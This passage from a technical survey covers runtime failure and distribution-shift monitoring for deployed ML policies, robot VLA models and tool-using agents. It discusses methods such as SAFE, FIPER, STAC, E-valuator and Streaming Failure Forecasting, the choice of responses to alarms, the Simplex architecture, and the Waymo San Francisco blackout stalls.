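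*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison from the previous section to recent rewards. KSWIN can raise an alarm when rewards improve as well as when they decline. When several agents work together, a change in one agent's policy can alter the others' rewards, so an alarm does not show where the problem started.

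Rewards may also fall too late to be useful. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) monitor how well a policy's observations and actions predict what happens next, and how well the result identifies what came before. In 168 trials with a simulated running robot and eight kinds of disturbance, their monitor detected 89% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 observation windows. A reward monitor detected 44%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

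Those percentages are based on treating every disturbance as something to detect. If the policy compensates for mild sensor noise and its reward barely falls, the reward monitor should not raise an alarm. Hafez and colleagues call such cases silent degradation, but under the definitions used here they are harmless shifts unless the reward later falls. Their monitor could also raise an alarm when any of four measures crossed a threshold of three standard deviations, while the reward monitor applied the same threshold to only one. The extra measures gave their monitor more chances to raise a false alarm as well as to detect a disturbance.

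### When only a few outcomes are known

Checking every outcome may be too expensive, but someone can often check a sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* supplements those checks with guesses from a second model. It estimates the current loss as

R = Y + η(G_unchecked − G_checked),

where Y is the average true loss on the checked runs, and the two G terms are the average losses that the second model's guesses imply for the unchecked and checked runs. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

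Suppose people check 100 runs and find that 20% failed, while the second model guesses that 13% did. For 1,500 unchecked runs, it guesses 10%. With η = 1, the estimate is 20 + (10 − 13) = 17%. The second model underestimates failures, but its higher guess for the checked runs suggests that they were harder than average, and the formula corrects for that.

The estimate is unbiased even if the guesses are poor. If the checked runs are a random sample, both G terms have the same expected value, so their difference averages zero and only Y remains. A support team that reviews only the conversations customers complain about doesn't have a random sample, and neither does a lender that observes repayment only for the applicants it approved. The monitor must also choose η from earlier data, because otherwise η could depend on the errors it is meant to reduce.

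Better guesses make the estimate less noisy. If there are 15 unchecked runs for each checked one, and the guessed and true failure rates are equal, guesses that correlate 0.8 with the truth can reduce the variance by 60%, compared with only 8% at a correlation of 0.3. Part of this benefit is lost because the estimate can now fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the confidence bounds must cover this wider range.

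The gains in the experiments were modest. Noise gradually increased in a stream of images, and a classifier's true average loss crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor, which used one checked image and 15 unchecked ones per step, raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the checked images raised one at about step 800, so adding the unchecked images shortened the delay by about a fifth. A monitor that used no checked images raised no alarm in the period tested.

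In a test on a question-answering language model, the loss crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450. The default settings in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer to raise an alarm.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Without outcomes, no one can tell from the data alone whether a change is harmful. Suppose a lender's model approves 100 applicants. In one possible world, 95 repay. In another, the town's largest employer closes three months later and only 70 repay. The applications are the same in both worlds, so the model's scores and anything a monitor could compute from them are also the same.

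As with the Seaquest check that never applied, a monitor can't raise alarms more often in the harmful world than in the harmless one, because the applications don't differ between the two. Collecting more applications therefore doesn't help.

To do better, a method needs an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. A common one is that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones. If the self-employed grow from a tenth of the applicants to half, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%, and the lender can calculate this without waiting for repayments.

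Even that assumption is not enough if the old data contains no inputs like the new ones. If students start applying to a lender that has never lent to students, the lender can't tell from its old records whether the model is right about them. The lender then needs a further assumption about how far the old patterns extend.

### Estimating errors without outcomes

The old records can show where the model tends to fail. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to estimate the first one's error on each input. These estimates are often inaccurate, so they serve only to separate high errors from low ones. The researchers choose a cut-off on old data with known outcomes, then track the share of new inputs whose estimated error exceeds it.

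Suppose a monitor flags inputs whose estimated error exceeds a cut-off. It flags 10% of the old inputs, and a fifth of those flags are wrong, so wrong flags make up 2% of all old inputs. In deployment, it flags 25% of inputs. If wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all inputs, at least 23% of the new inputs have high errors, minus a margin for chance. The monitor compares this figure with the old rate of high errors plus a tolerance.

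The method assumes that the condition on wrong flags holds. The condition fails if many new inputs resemble the old difficult cases but the model handles them well. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their tests. Even when the condition holds, it protects only against false alarms. If the model begins to fail on inputs with low estimated errors, as it would when the employer closes, the share of flagged inputs doesn't change and the monitor misses the failure.

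The method was tested on 7,273 artificial shifts, made by bringing back kinds of data that had been largely removed from training. A test that used the true errors found a harmful change in only 2,971 of them. On average across four datasets, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and about 11% of its alarms were false. A test of the average loss that used the estimated errors directly caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

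Natural changes were harder to detect. Income models were trained on 2014 census data from individual US states, then applied to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the shifts it missed may have been unimportant.

### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can measure how unfamiliar an input is, and it also sets a minimum for their average error rate. When two models disagree about an input, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 15%, although one model could be making all the errors.

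*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) looks for such disagreement by training further models to agree with the deployed one on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If these models disagree with it much more on the new inputs than on a fresh sample of old ones, the test raises an alarm, because the old data do not determine the answers for the new inputs.

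This approach assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has not changed, and that the deployed model is wrong on many of the disputed inputs. In CoinRun, for example, a policy that runs to the coin and one that runs to the end of the level would disagree once someone moved the coin, but their disagreement would not show which one the makers wanted. Amoukou and colleagues note that disagreement measures, like other rules of thumb for estimating errors without outcomes, rely on assumptions that do not always hold and so cannot offer guarantees.

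### Changes that a policy never encounters

Two different environments can look identical under a given policy, even if every reward is visible. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) describes a robot with a joint that loses strength while the current task doesn't use it. The robot's observations and actions follow the same distribution as before, so watching it reveals nothing about the fault. The fault is harmless in the current task but may be harmful in the next one.

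Unlike the lender, the robot can run an experiment. In Nguyen and Huynh's method, it makes short test movements and compares the responses with those predicted for a healthy joint and for a weakened one. It chooses the movements that should most reduce the expected loss from a wrong diagnosis for the time they take. The method still assumes that no more than one mechanism is faulty at a time, and it depends on both predictions being accurate.

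## Predicting failure from a policy's actions and internal state

A monitor that tracks outcomes can detect a failure only after the run ends. During the run, engineers can examine the policy's planned actions and the internal activations behind them to try to raise an alarm before the task fails.

Most of this work is on robots, increasingly ones that run vision-language-action (VLA) models. A VLA takes camera images, readings from the robot and a written instruction, and returns movement commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it further on robot demonstrations. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure monitor, puts the success rate of recent VLAs at 80% to 90% on tasks they were trained on and 30% to 60% on new ones.

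These policies plan a sequence of several actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few, and the policy then plans again from a new image. Monitors are again usually evaluated by AUROC, which here is the chance that a failing run gets a higher score than a successful one.

### Plans that contradict each other

Suppose a policy plans 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans again. The second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one. If the old plan passes an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the robot may hit it.

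Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a score called STAC on this overlap. Many policies choose at random among several good ways of doing a task, so two single plans can differ when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share. The score is the running total,

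η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j,

after j comparisons. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, so about 5% of new successful runs should cause a false alarm if conditions stay the same. They used 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for the real one, and 10 runs can only give a rough 95th percentile.

In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successful runs. Some runs used boxes of unfamiliar sizes, which the policy could often still close. In the successful runs with these boxes, STAC raised false alarms 7% of the time, while detectors that compared the robots' observations with normal ones raised them every time.

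A policy can also fail while its actions remain consistent with one another. In tests made up mainly of such cases, STAC detected only 44% of failures. To catch these failures, Agia and colleagues added a second model, GPT-4o or Claude, which judges whether the robot is failing. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to reply, a delay that matters less when a robot has stalled than when it is moving erratically. When given a single image instead of the video, it judged every run a failure.

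The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either part does. It caught 93% of those failures, but its false-alarm rate was about seven percentage points higher. On a real robot that pushed a chair, it caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. A policy with the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, would probably plan consistently too, so only the second model would have a chance of detecting the failure.

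### Unfamiliar views and scattered plans

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe FIPER, a stricter monitor that requires two signs at once. The first is an unfamiliar view, which FIPER scores by applying random network distillation to the features the policy extracts from its camera images. The second is scatter among the plans in a sampled batch.

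FIPER measures scatter by entropy rather than variance. Suppose five of ten sampled plans would move the robot's hand 10 cm to the left and the other five 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 10 cm, but the entropy is only 1 bit because the policy has just two clear options. If the ten plans are instead spread evenly, 1 cm apart, the policy has no clear option, and the entropy with 1 cm bins is 3.3 bits even though the standard deviation is only 2.9 cm. FIPER calculates the entropy separately for each future action in the chunk and adds up the results.

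Both scores are sums over a sliding window of recent steps, and FIPER raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. Training and calibration need only successful runs, again 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The five test tasks were sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object into place, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. In some runs, Römer and colleagues changed the objects or their starting positions.

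FIPER caught 92% of the failures, and its first alarm came on average 30% of the way to the time limit. But it raised alarms in 35% of the successful runs, although the nominal limits on false alarms were between 1% and 10%. The threshold that gave the best results has no guarantee, and no guarantee based on normal runs covers successes under changed conditions. With a threshold guaranteed for normal runs, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successes. Römer and colleagues also chose the window lengths and the type of threshold for both FIPER and its competitors based on results from the same five tasks.

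Requiring both signs still helped a great deal. With the best threshold, a version that needed only one sign caught every failure but raised alarms in 95% of successful runs.

### Reading failure from the activations

Sampling many plans is slow for a large model. According to *SAFE*, drawing ten plans rather than one makes the VLA π₀ take 1.5 times as long and a variant, π₀-FAST, 2.2 times as long. The SAFE monitor instead uses the activations in the VLA's last layer, which the policy already computes, and adds less than a millisecond.

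SAFE learns from recordings of both successful and failed runs. Each recording needs one label, for whether the run failed, and nobody has to mark when it went wrong. In one version, a small network g turns the activations e at each step into a number, a sigmoid function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the score is the running total:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

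Training raises this total for failed runs and lowers it for successful ones. Another version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single score between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold changes during a run and is calibrated on successful runs so that at most a share α of new successful runs should ever cross it.

The harder test used tasks for which SAFE had no recordings. Over four combinations of policy and simulator, the version with the running total averaged an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. The best alternative, which measured whether the activations were closer to stored failures or stored successes, reached 0.74 on new tasks. Scores based on the policy's confidence in its own output reached 0.54 to 0.62 on the two policies that provide a confidence measure.

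In two of the published examples, the robot missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper. Placing is a valid action and the robot's software reported no error, but SAFE's score crossed the threshold. A plot of π₀-FAST's activations suggests why the score also works on new tasks, since activations from failing runs of different tasks fell in the same region. The threshold's guarantee may not hold on new tasks, because it assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which came from the familiar tasks.

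### Estimating progress

Recordings of failures are hard to get if each one risks breaking something. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need only successful runs, because their monitor learns to read how much of the task is left. In a successful run of T steps, the share remaining at step t is 1 − t/T, so the labels cost nothing. A linear formula then estimates that share from the activations z in one layer of the policy:

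remaining = wᵀz + b.

The score compares this estimate with the schedule of an average successful run, of length μ:

s = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ).

If successful runs last 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35, and the robot is well behind. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and never causes an alarm. Bhardwaj and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs held out of training.

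The probe was tested on π₀.₅, a later VLA, in 600 runs of six simulated tasks, and half of the runs failed. Its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.93 for SAFE, whose training data also included 300 failures. On tasks left out of training, both scored about 0.90. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per step, compared with about 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a four-billion-parameter model that judges progress from video.

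The table shows the percentage of failures each monitor had caught by each point in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Monitor | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 |
| SAFE, running total | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 |
| Robometer, retrained on these tasks | 0 | 34 | 62 | 72 |

Most of the alarms came in the second half of the run, when there may be little left to save.

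On a real arm, the probe's AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is much worse than guessing. The paper reports an average of 0.78 over the six tasks, but the six per-task figures average 0.72. FAIL-Detect, which detects unfamiliar activations, averages 0.76 by the same calculation. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to affect the activations much. That does not explain why probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring runs.

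### Beating the clock

A robot stops when it succeeds, but often keeps trying until the time limit when it fails. Failing runs therefore tend to last longer, and a monitor can get excellent results by measuring only time. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), a score based only on elapsed time detected 100% of the failures on LIBERO-Spatial, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

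Such a clock is only a timeout, set to go off when 90% of successful runs would have finished. A run still going then is probably in trouble. A timeout is useful and needs no access to the policy, but it can't give early warning.

Jadhav and colleagues remove the effect by comparing runs of the same task only up to the length of that task's shortest recorded run. The clock's AUROC then drops to exactly 0.5, because all runs have lasted equally long at each point of comparison.

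Several of the scores above partly measure elapsed time. STAC's total, for example, grows with every new plan. When Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sliding windows, the totals did much better on tasks where failures last much longer than successes, but raised alarms much later. They concluded that totals detect failures mainly by how long the failures last.

The progress probe has a similar problem. Suppose successful runs average 200 steps, and a robot gets stuck when the probe estimates that 10% of the task is left. The score rises from 0.1 at step 200 to 1.1 at step 400, though neither the robot nor the estimate has changed. Bhardwaj and colleagues took the highest score over each whole run and don't mention cutting long runs short, so elapsed time may account for part of their 0.91.

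The SAFE paper's main text defines the measure as the highest score over the entire run, but Jadhav and colleagues write that SAFE cut each run to the length of the task's shortest run. The LSTM version, which has no running total, did almost as well as the version that has one. This is weak evidence that the scores reflect more than run length, since an LSTM can learn to count steps.

### Agents that use tools

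Language-model agents leave a log of steps rather than producing action chunks. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each log entry to a label, such as search, edit or execute. They build an automaton with one state for each label and one for the start. They draw an arrow from one state to another if the second label followed the first in the recorded runs, but drop most arrows seen only once. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, 2,000 runs gave an automaton with 25 states.

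The counts on the arrows give the probability P of each next step, and the surprise of a step is −log₂ P. A step that follows half the time has a surprise of 1 bit, and one that follows once in 64 times has a surprise of 6 bits.

Whether a run fits the automaton predicted failure only about as well as chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Failing agents take the same kinds of step in the same permitted orders, as expected when failures are silent. Cho and colleagues did better with a classifier that used the frequency of each state, the length of messages, the number of errors and how surprising the steps were. Its AUROC on new runs was 0.80 for SWE-agent and 0.94 for agents giving telephone customers technical support. On SWE-agent, the length of the run alone gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.79 for features of its structure.

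Those scores use complete runs. For live use, Cho and colleagues tried two simple rules, one based on how much the agent goes round in cycles and the other on how many different states it has visited. The rules caught 95.5% of SWE-agent's failures, on average a third of the way through the run, and 85.9% of the alarms were correct. But 84.3% of the runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would catch every failure and be correct 84.3% of the time. The figures imply that the rules also raised alarms in about 84% of the successful runs. When used to rank runs at about that point, the automaton's features had an AUROC of 0.66, which is a real but weak early signal.

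Many developers already have a judge model that scores each step of an agent's work. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn such scores into alarms with a limit on how many are false. After each step, their method estimates

M = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if it will succeed).

By Bayes' rule, M is the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure at the start. Suppose an agent fails 30% of its runs, and after three steps a classifier puts the chance of failure at 60%. The odds have risen from 0.43 to 1.5, so M is 3.5. If M were exact, raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α would limit the false alarm rate to α, by the same argument as for the sequential tests described earlier. Among all valid scores of that kind, M grows fastest on average in failing runs.

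In practice, a classifier has to estimate M from past runs, so Sadhuka and colleagues don't rely on 1/α. They record the highest M in each of a separate set of successful runs and choose the threshold from those values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-alarm rate on new runs is then at most α. This needs at least

ln δ / ln(1 − α)

successful runs, which is 59 when both limits are 5%, and 299 when α is 1%. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

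Across six datasets and three agents, E-valuator stayed closer to its false-alarm limit and caught more failures than thresholds on the judge's raw scores. On one dataset, stopping runs at the alarm kept 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The method works with any judge, but a poor judge will still miss most failures, and the false-alarm limit holds only while new runs come from the same conditions as the old ones.

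### Monitors go out of date too

A failure monitor trained before deployment is itself a fixed strategy, and the policy it watches is one of the conditions it was designed for. Cho and colleagues used customer-service runs from four language models that did the same tasks with the same tools. Failure predictors trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others, with a low of 0.54 for the worst pair. An engineer who replaces the model inside an agent may therefore make the monitor much worse at predicting failures without getting any warning.

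Jadhav and colleagues measured the same effect on robots, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small real arms. Each run had been labelled by a person as a success or a failure. The researchers fitted a monitor to 10 runs of one task and calibrated it on five more. They then gave it further runs of that task before switching, without warning, to another task or another version of the policy. Each task had its own version of the VLA, so the switch usually changed both the task and the network whose activations the monitor was reading. When the monitor was left frozen, its average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.536.

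Changing the alarm threshold can't fix this because it doesn't change the order of the scores. Retraining the whole monitor requires data that isn't available just after a switch. Jadhav and colleagues developed Streaming Failure Forecasting (SFF), which instead refits only the monitor's last layer after every run.

At each planning step, the fixed layers produce a list z of 130 numbers, one of which is the share of the time limit used so far. The score is θᵀz, where θ holds the weights of the last layer. After run e, SFF chooses the θ that minimises

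Σ_k (ρ^(e−k) / n_k) Σ_c (y_k − θᵀz_c)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖² + δ‖θ‖².

Here y_k is 1 if run k failed and 0 if it succeeded, and c counts the n_k planning steps in that run. Dividing by n_k stops long runs from counting for more than short ones. The factor ρ, which was 0.999, makes old runs fade slowly. The term with a pulls θ towards θ̄, the weights from the original training, and δ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The answer has an exact form,

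θ_e = [A_e + (a + δ)I]⁻¹ (b_e + aθ̄),

where I is the identity matrix and

A_e = ρA_(e−1) + (1/n_e) Σ_c z_c z_cᵀ and b_e = ρb_(e−1) + (y_e/n_e) Σ_c z_c.

SFF stores only the running sums A and b, so it never needs old recordings and its memory use doesn't grow.

A stripped-down case shows what a does. If z were always just the number 1, and nothing faded, θ would be an estimate of the failure rate, equal to

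(failures so far + a × original estimate) / (runs so far + a).

With a = 10, the original training counts for as much as ten runs. An original estimate of 20% would rise to 40% after six failures in ten runs.

The alarm threshold τ moves only after a successful run, by

τ ← τ + η(alarm − α),

where "alarm" is 1 if the run caused one and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises τ by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005, and the two balance when one success in ten causes an alarm. After N successes, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of the target, which is a useful limit after 1,000 successes and almost worthless after 50.

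Failed runs have to be left out because alarms on them are correct. When Jadhav and colleagues updated τ after every run, correct alarms kept raising it. In one set of simulations, the false-alarm rate dropped to 0.5%, but the share of failures caught fell from 94% to 29%.

The table gives the AUROC on the real recordings. The "full reset" monitor was given the exact time of the switch and retrained from scratch on runs from the new task.

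| VLA | Frozen, before switch | Frozen, after | Full reset, after | SFF, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π₀.₅ | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π₀ | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

The frozen monitor for π₀ was already poor before the switch, so it had little room to get worse. In the first ten runs after a switch, SFF did no better than the frozen monitor, with both at 0.53, but by runs 21 to 30 it had reached 0.71 against 0.51. Learning made the predictions worse before the switch, when SFF averaged 0.56 and the frozen monitor 0.62. Even with the final score of 0.656, about a third of the comparisons between a failing run and a successful one come out in the wrong order.

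Jadhav and colleagues also ran five sets of simulated tests in which the light dimmed, objects changed colour, the camera moved or the gripper wore down. "Reset on alarm" means retraining the monitor when a statistical test detects a change. "Unfamiliarity" is the Mahalanobis distance from earlier successes.

| Test set | Frozen | Reset on alarm | Unfamiliarity | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
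| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.805 | 0.748 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.802 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting scenes | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.756 | 0.752 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, policy trained by the researchers | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.629 | 0.656 |

SFF beat the frozen monitor by 0.02 to 0.05 in the first four sets. It did not help in the last set, where the policy was a version of SmolVLA that Jadhav and colleagues had trained themselves. The difference there, −0.008, is small enough to be chance. But the results got steadily worse when they weakened the pull towards the original weights in that set, so the monitor seems to have learned nothing useful from the outcomes. Resetting on alarm was worse than doing nothing in every set, because it discarded what the monitor had learned from earlier conditions.

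In the simulations, SFF's false-alarm rate was between 8% and 9%, close to the target of 10%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. The real recordings provide little evidence about false alarms, because five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10% rate. Nobody has yet run SFF on a live robot.

SFF also depends on learning how each run ended. In the real recordings, hiding half of the outcomes lowered its AUROC by 0.06, and reversing a fifth of them lowered it by 0.036. Alarms can hide outcomes too, because if a robot stops when the alarm sounds, no one learns whether it would have succeeded. In simulations where half of the alarms ended the run, the AUROC fell by at most 0.02. Jadhav and colleagues did not test what happens when every alarm ends the run.

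## What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm is only as useful as the response to it. In the tests on agent-written programs, quick alarms added little when the agent repairing the program usually failed. The table lists the main responses and what each one requires.

| Response | Time | Information | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Enough to come to rest | Little beyond the alarm | A place where standing still does no harm |
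| Switch to a simpler controller | Enough for that controller to take over | The system's current state | A state from which the simpler controller can keep the system safe |
| Ask a person or a stronger model | The wait for an answer, plus time to act on it | Whatever the helper needs to judge the situation | Somewhere to wait |
| Repair the strategy | Minutes to weeks | A record of the failure, or a way to reproduce it | Another way to do the task, or permission to leave it undone |

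Only a repair deals with the cause, but it is usually the slowest response, so a temporary measure has to keep the system safe until the repair is ready. Waymo, for example, kept its cars off freeways for weeks in 2026 while it prepared software that recognised construction zones better.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is outside the design conditions. A monitor catches 95% of those runs and raises false alarms on 3% of the others. In 100,000 runs, it catches 95 of the 100 outside the conditions and raises 2,997 false alarms. Only 95 of its 3,092 alarms, about 3%, are real.

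Catching every bad run would raise the share of alarms that are correct only slightly, to 3.2%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.3% would raise it to 24%.

Repeated alarms also help confirm a change if it lasts, as in the sequential tests described earlier. If false alarms are independent, the chance that conditions have changed rises to about 50% after a second alarm in a row and to 97% after a third. But waiting for more alarms allows more failures.

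### When an alarm is worth answering

Let L be the cost of a failure that nobody interrupts, s the share of that cost that the response prevents, and C the cost of responding. If the chance of failure is p, responding saves psL on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (sL).

A needless call wastes C, and a miss gives up a saving of sL − C.

Suppose every run outside the conditions fails, and a response costs $1 and always works. If a failure costs $100, the threshold is 1%, so the monitor's alarms are worth answering even though 97 in 100 are false. Over 100,000 runs, the responses cost $3,092 and prevent $9,500 of damage. If a failure costs only $20, the threshold is 5% and answering the alarms loses money. Answering them also loses money at $100 per failure if the response prevents only a fifth of the damage.

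Most monitors produce a score, not a chance of failure. By Bayes' rule, the monitor should raise an alarm when the score is more likely in a failing run than in a healthy one by a factor of at least

[(1 − π) / π] × [C / (sL − C)],

where π is the share of runs that fail. E-valuator's M estimates the same ratio for language-model agents. With π at 1 in 1,000 and a failure cost of $100, the factor is about 10. If failures become ten times as common, it drops to 1. A threshold that suits normal conditions is therefore too strict for a period when failures are more likely.

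C and s are constants in the formula, but both can depend on how often the monitor raises an alarm. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, warn that too many requests can frustrate operators and lead to alert fatigue. A fatigued operator may handle real alarms badly, which lowers s.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: the main controller, a backup controller and a decision module that switches to the backup when the system is about to break a safety limit. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

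The decision module has to switch to the backup controller while it can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep the system within recoverable states from then on. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable only if the wall is at least 40 metres away.

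The module must also allow for what might happen before its next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the module has to switch at about 43 metres. An alarm at 30 metres is too late to prevent the crash, although braking would still halve the impact speed.

In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable. If the conditions for switching in each direction were the same, the system might switch back and forth between controllers at the boundary.

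Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be difficult, especially if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands.

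However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects against faults in the main controller, but a crash of the computer that runs all three parts could defeat it. The backup is also designed for particular conditions. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 metres to stop, so a module that switches at 43 metres switches far too late.

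### When stopping does harm

Stopping needs no second controller and very little information, which makes it an attractive fallback. But a stopped machine may be in someone's way.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

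According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The cars had few problems during the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask for the cars' removal (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

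Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or others retrieved the rest by hand. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates how often cars got stuck at dark signals.

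The city reports more serious consequences than Waymo does. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.) City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo conceded that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

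Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure".

### One cause, many requests

A remote worker could have answered any one of those cars quickly, but a single cause made many of them request help at once. Support teams are usually sized for problems that arise separately.

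An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can overwhelm a team. Suppose 20 assistants serve 800 cars. Each car needs help once every 100 minutes of driving, and each request takes one assistant a minute to handle. About eight requests arrive per minute, so the assistants keep up easily. Then a power cut makes each car need help once every 10 minutes of driving. The assistants can answer only 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 40 minutes on average. It drives for 10 of those minutes and is stopped for the other 30, so three quarters of the fleet is stopped at any moment. The team would need at least 73 assistants to keep up.

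The example doesn't account for traffic. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so a car that received help might still be stuck until another moved. A system that treats each car separately may handle this badly.

Answering the whole fleet at once is more efficient. Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and that staff can mark a region as blacked out so cars there don't need to ask at each dark light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A request from one car is routine, but hundreds at once suggest that conditions have changed.

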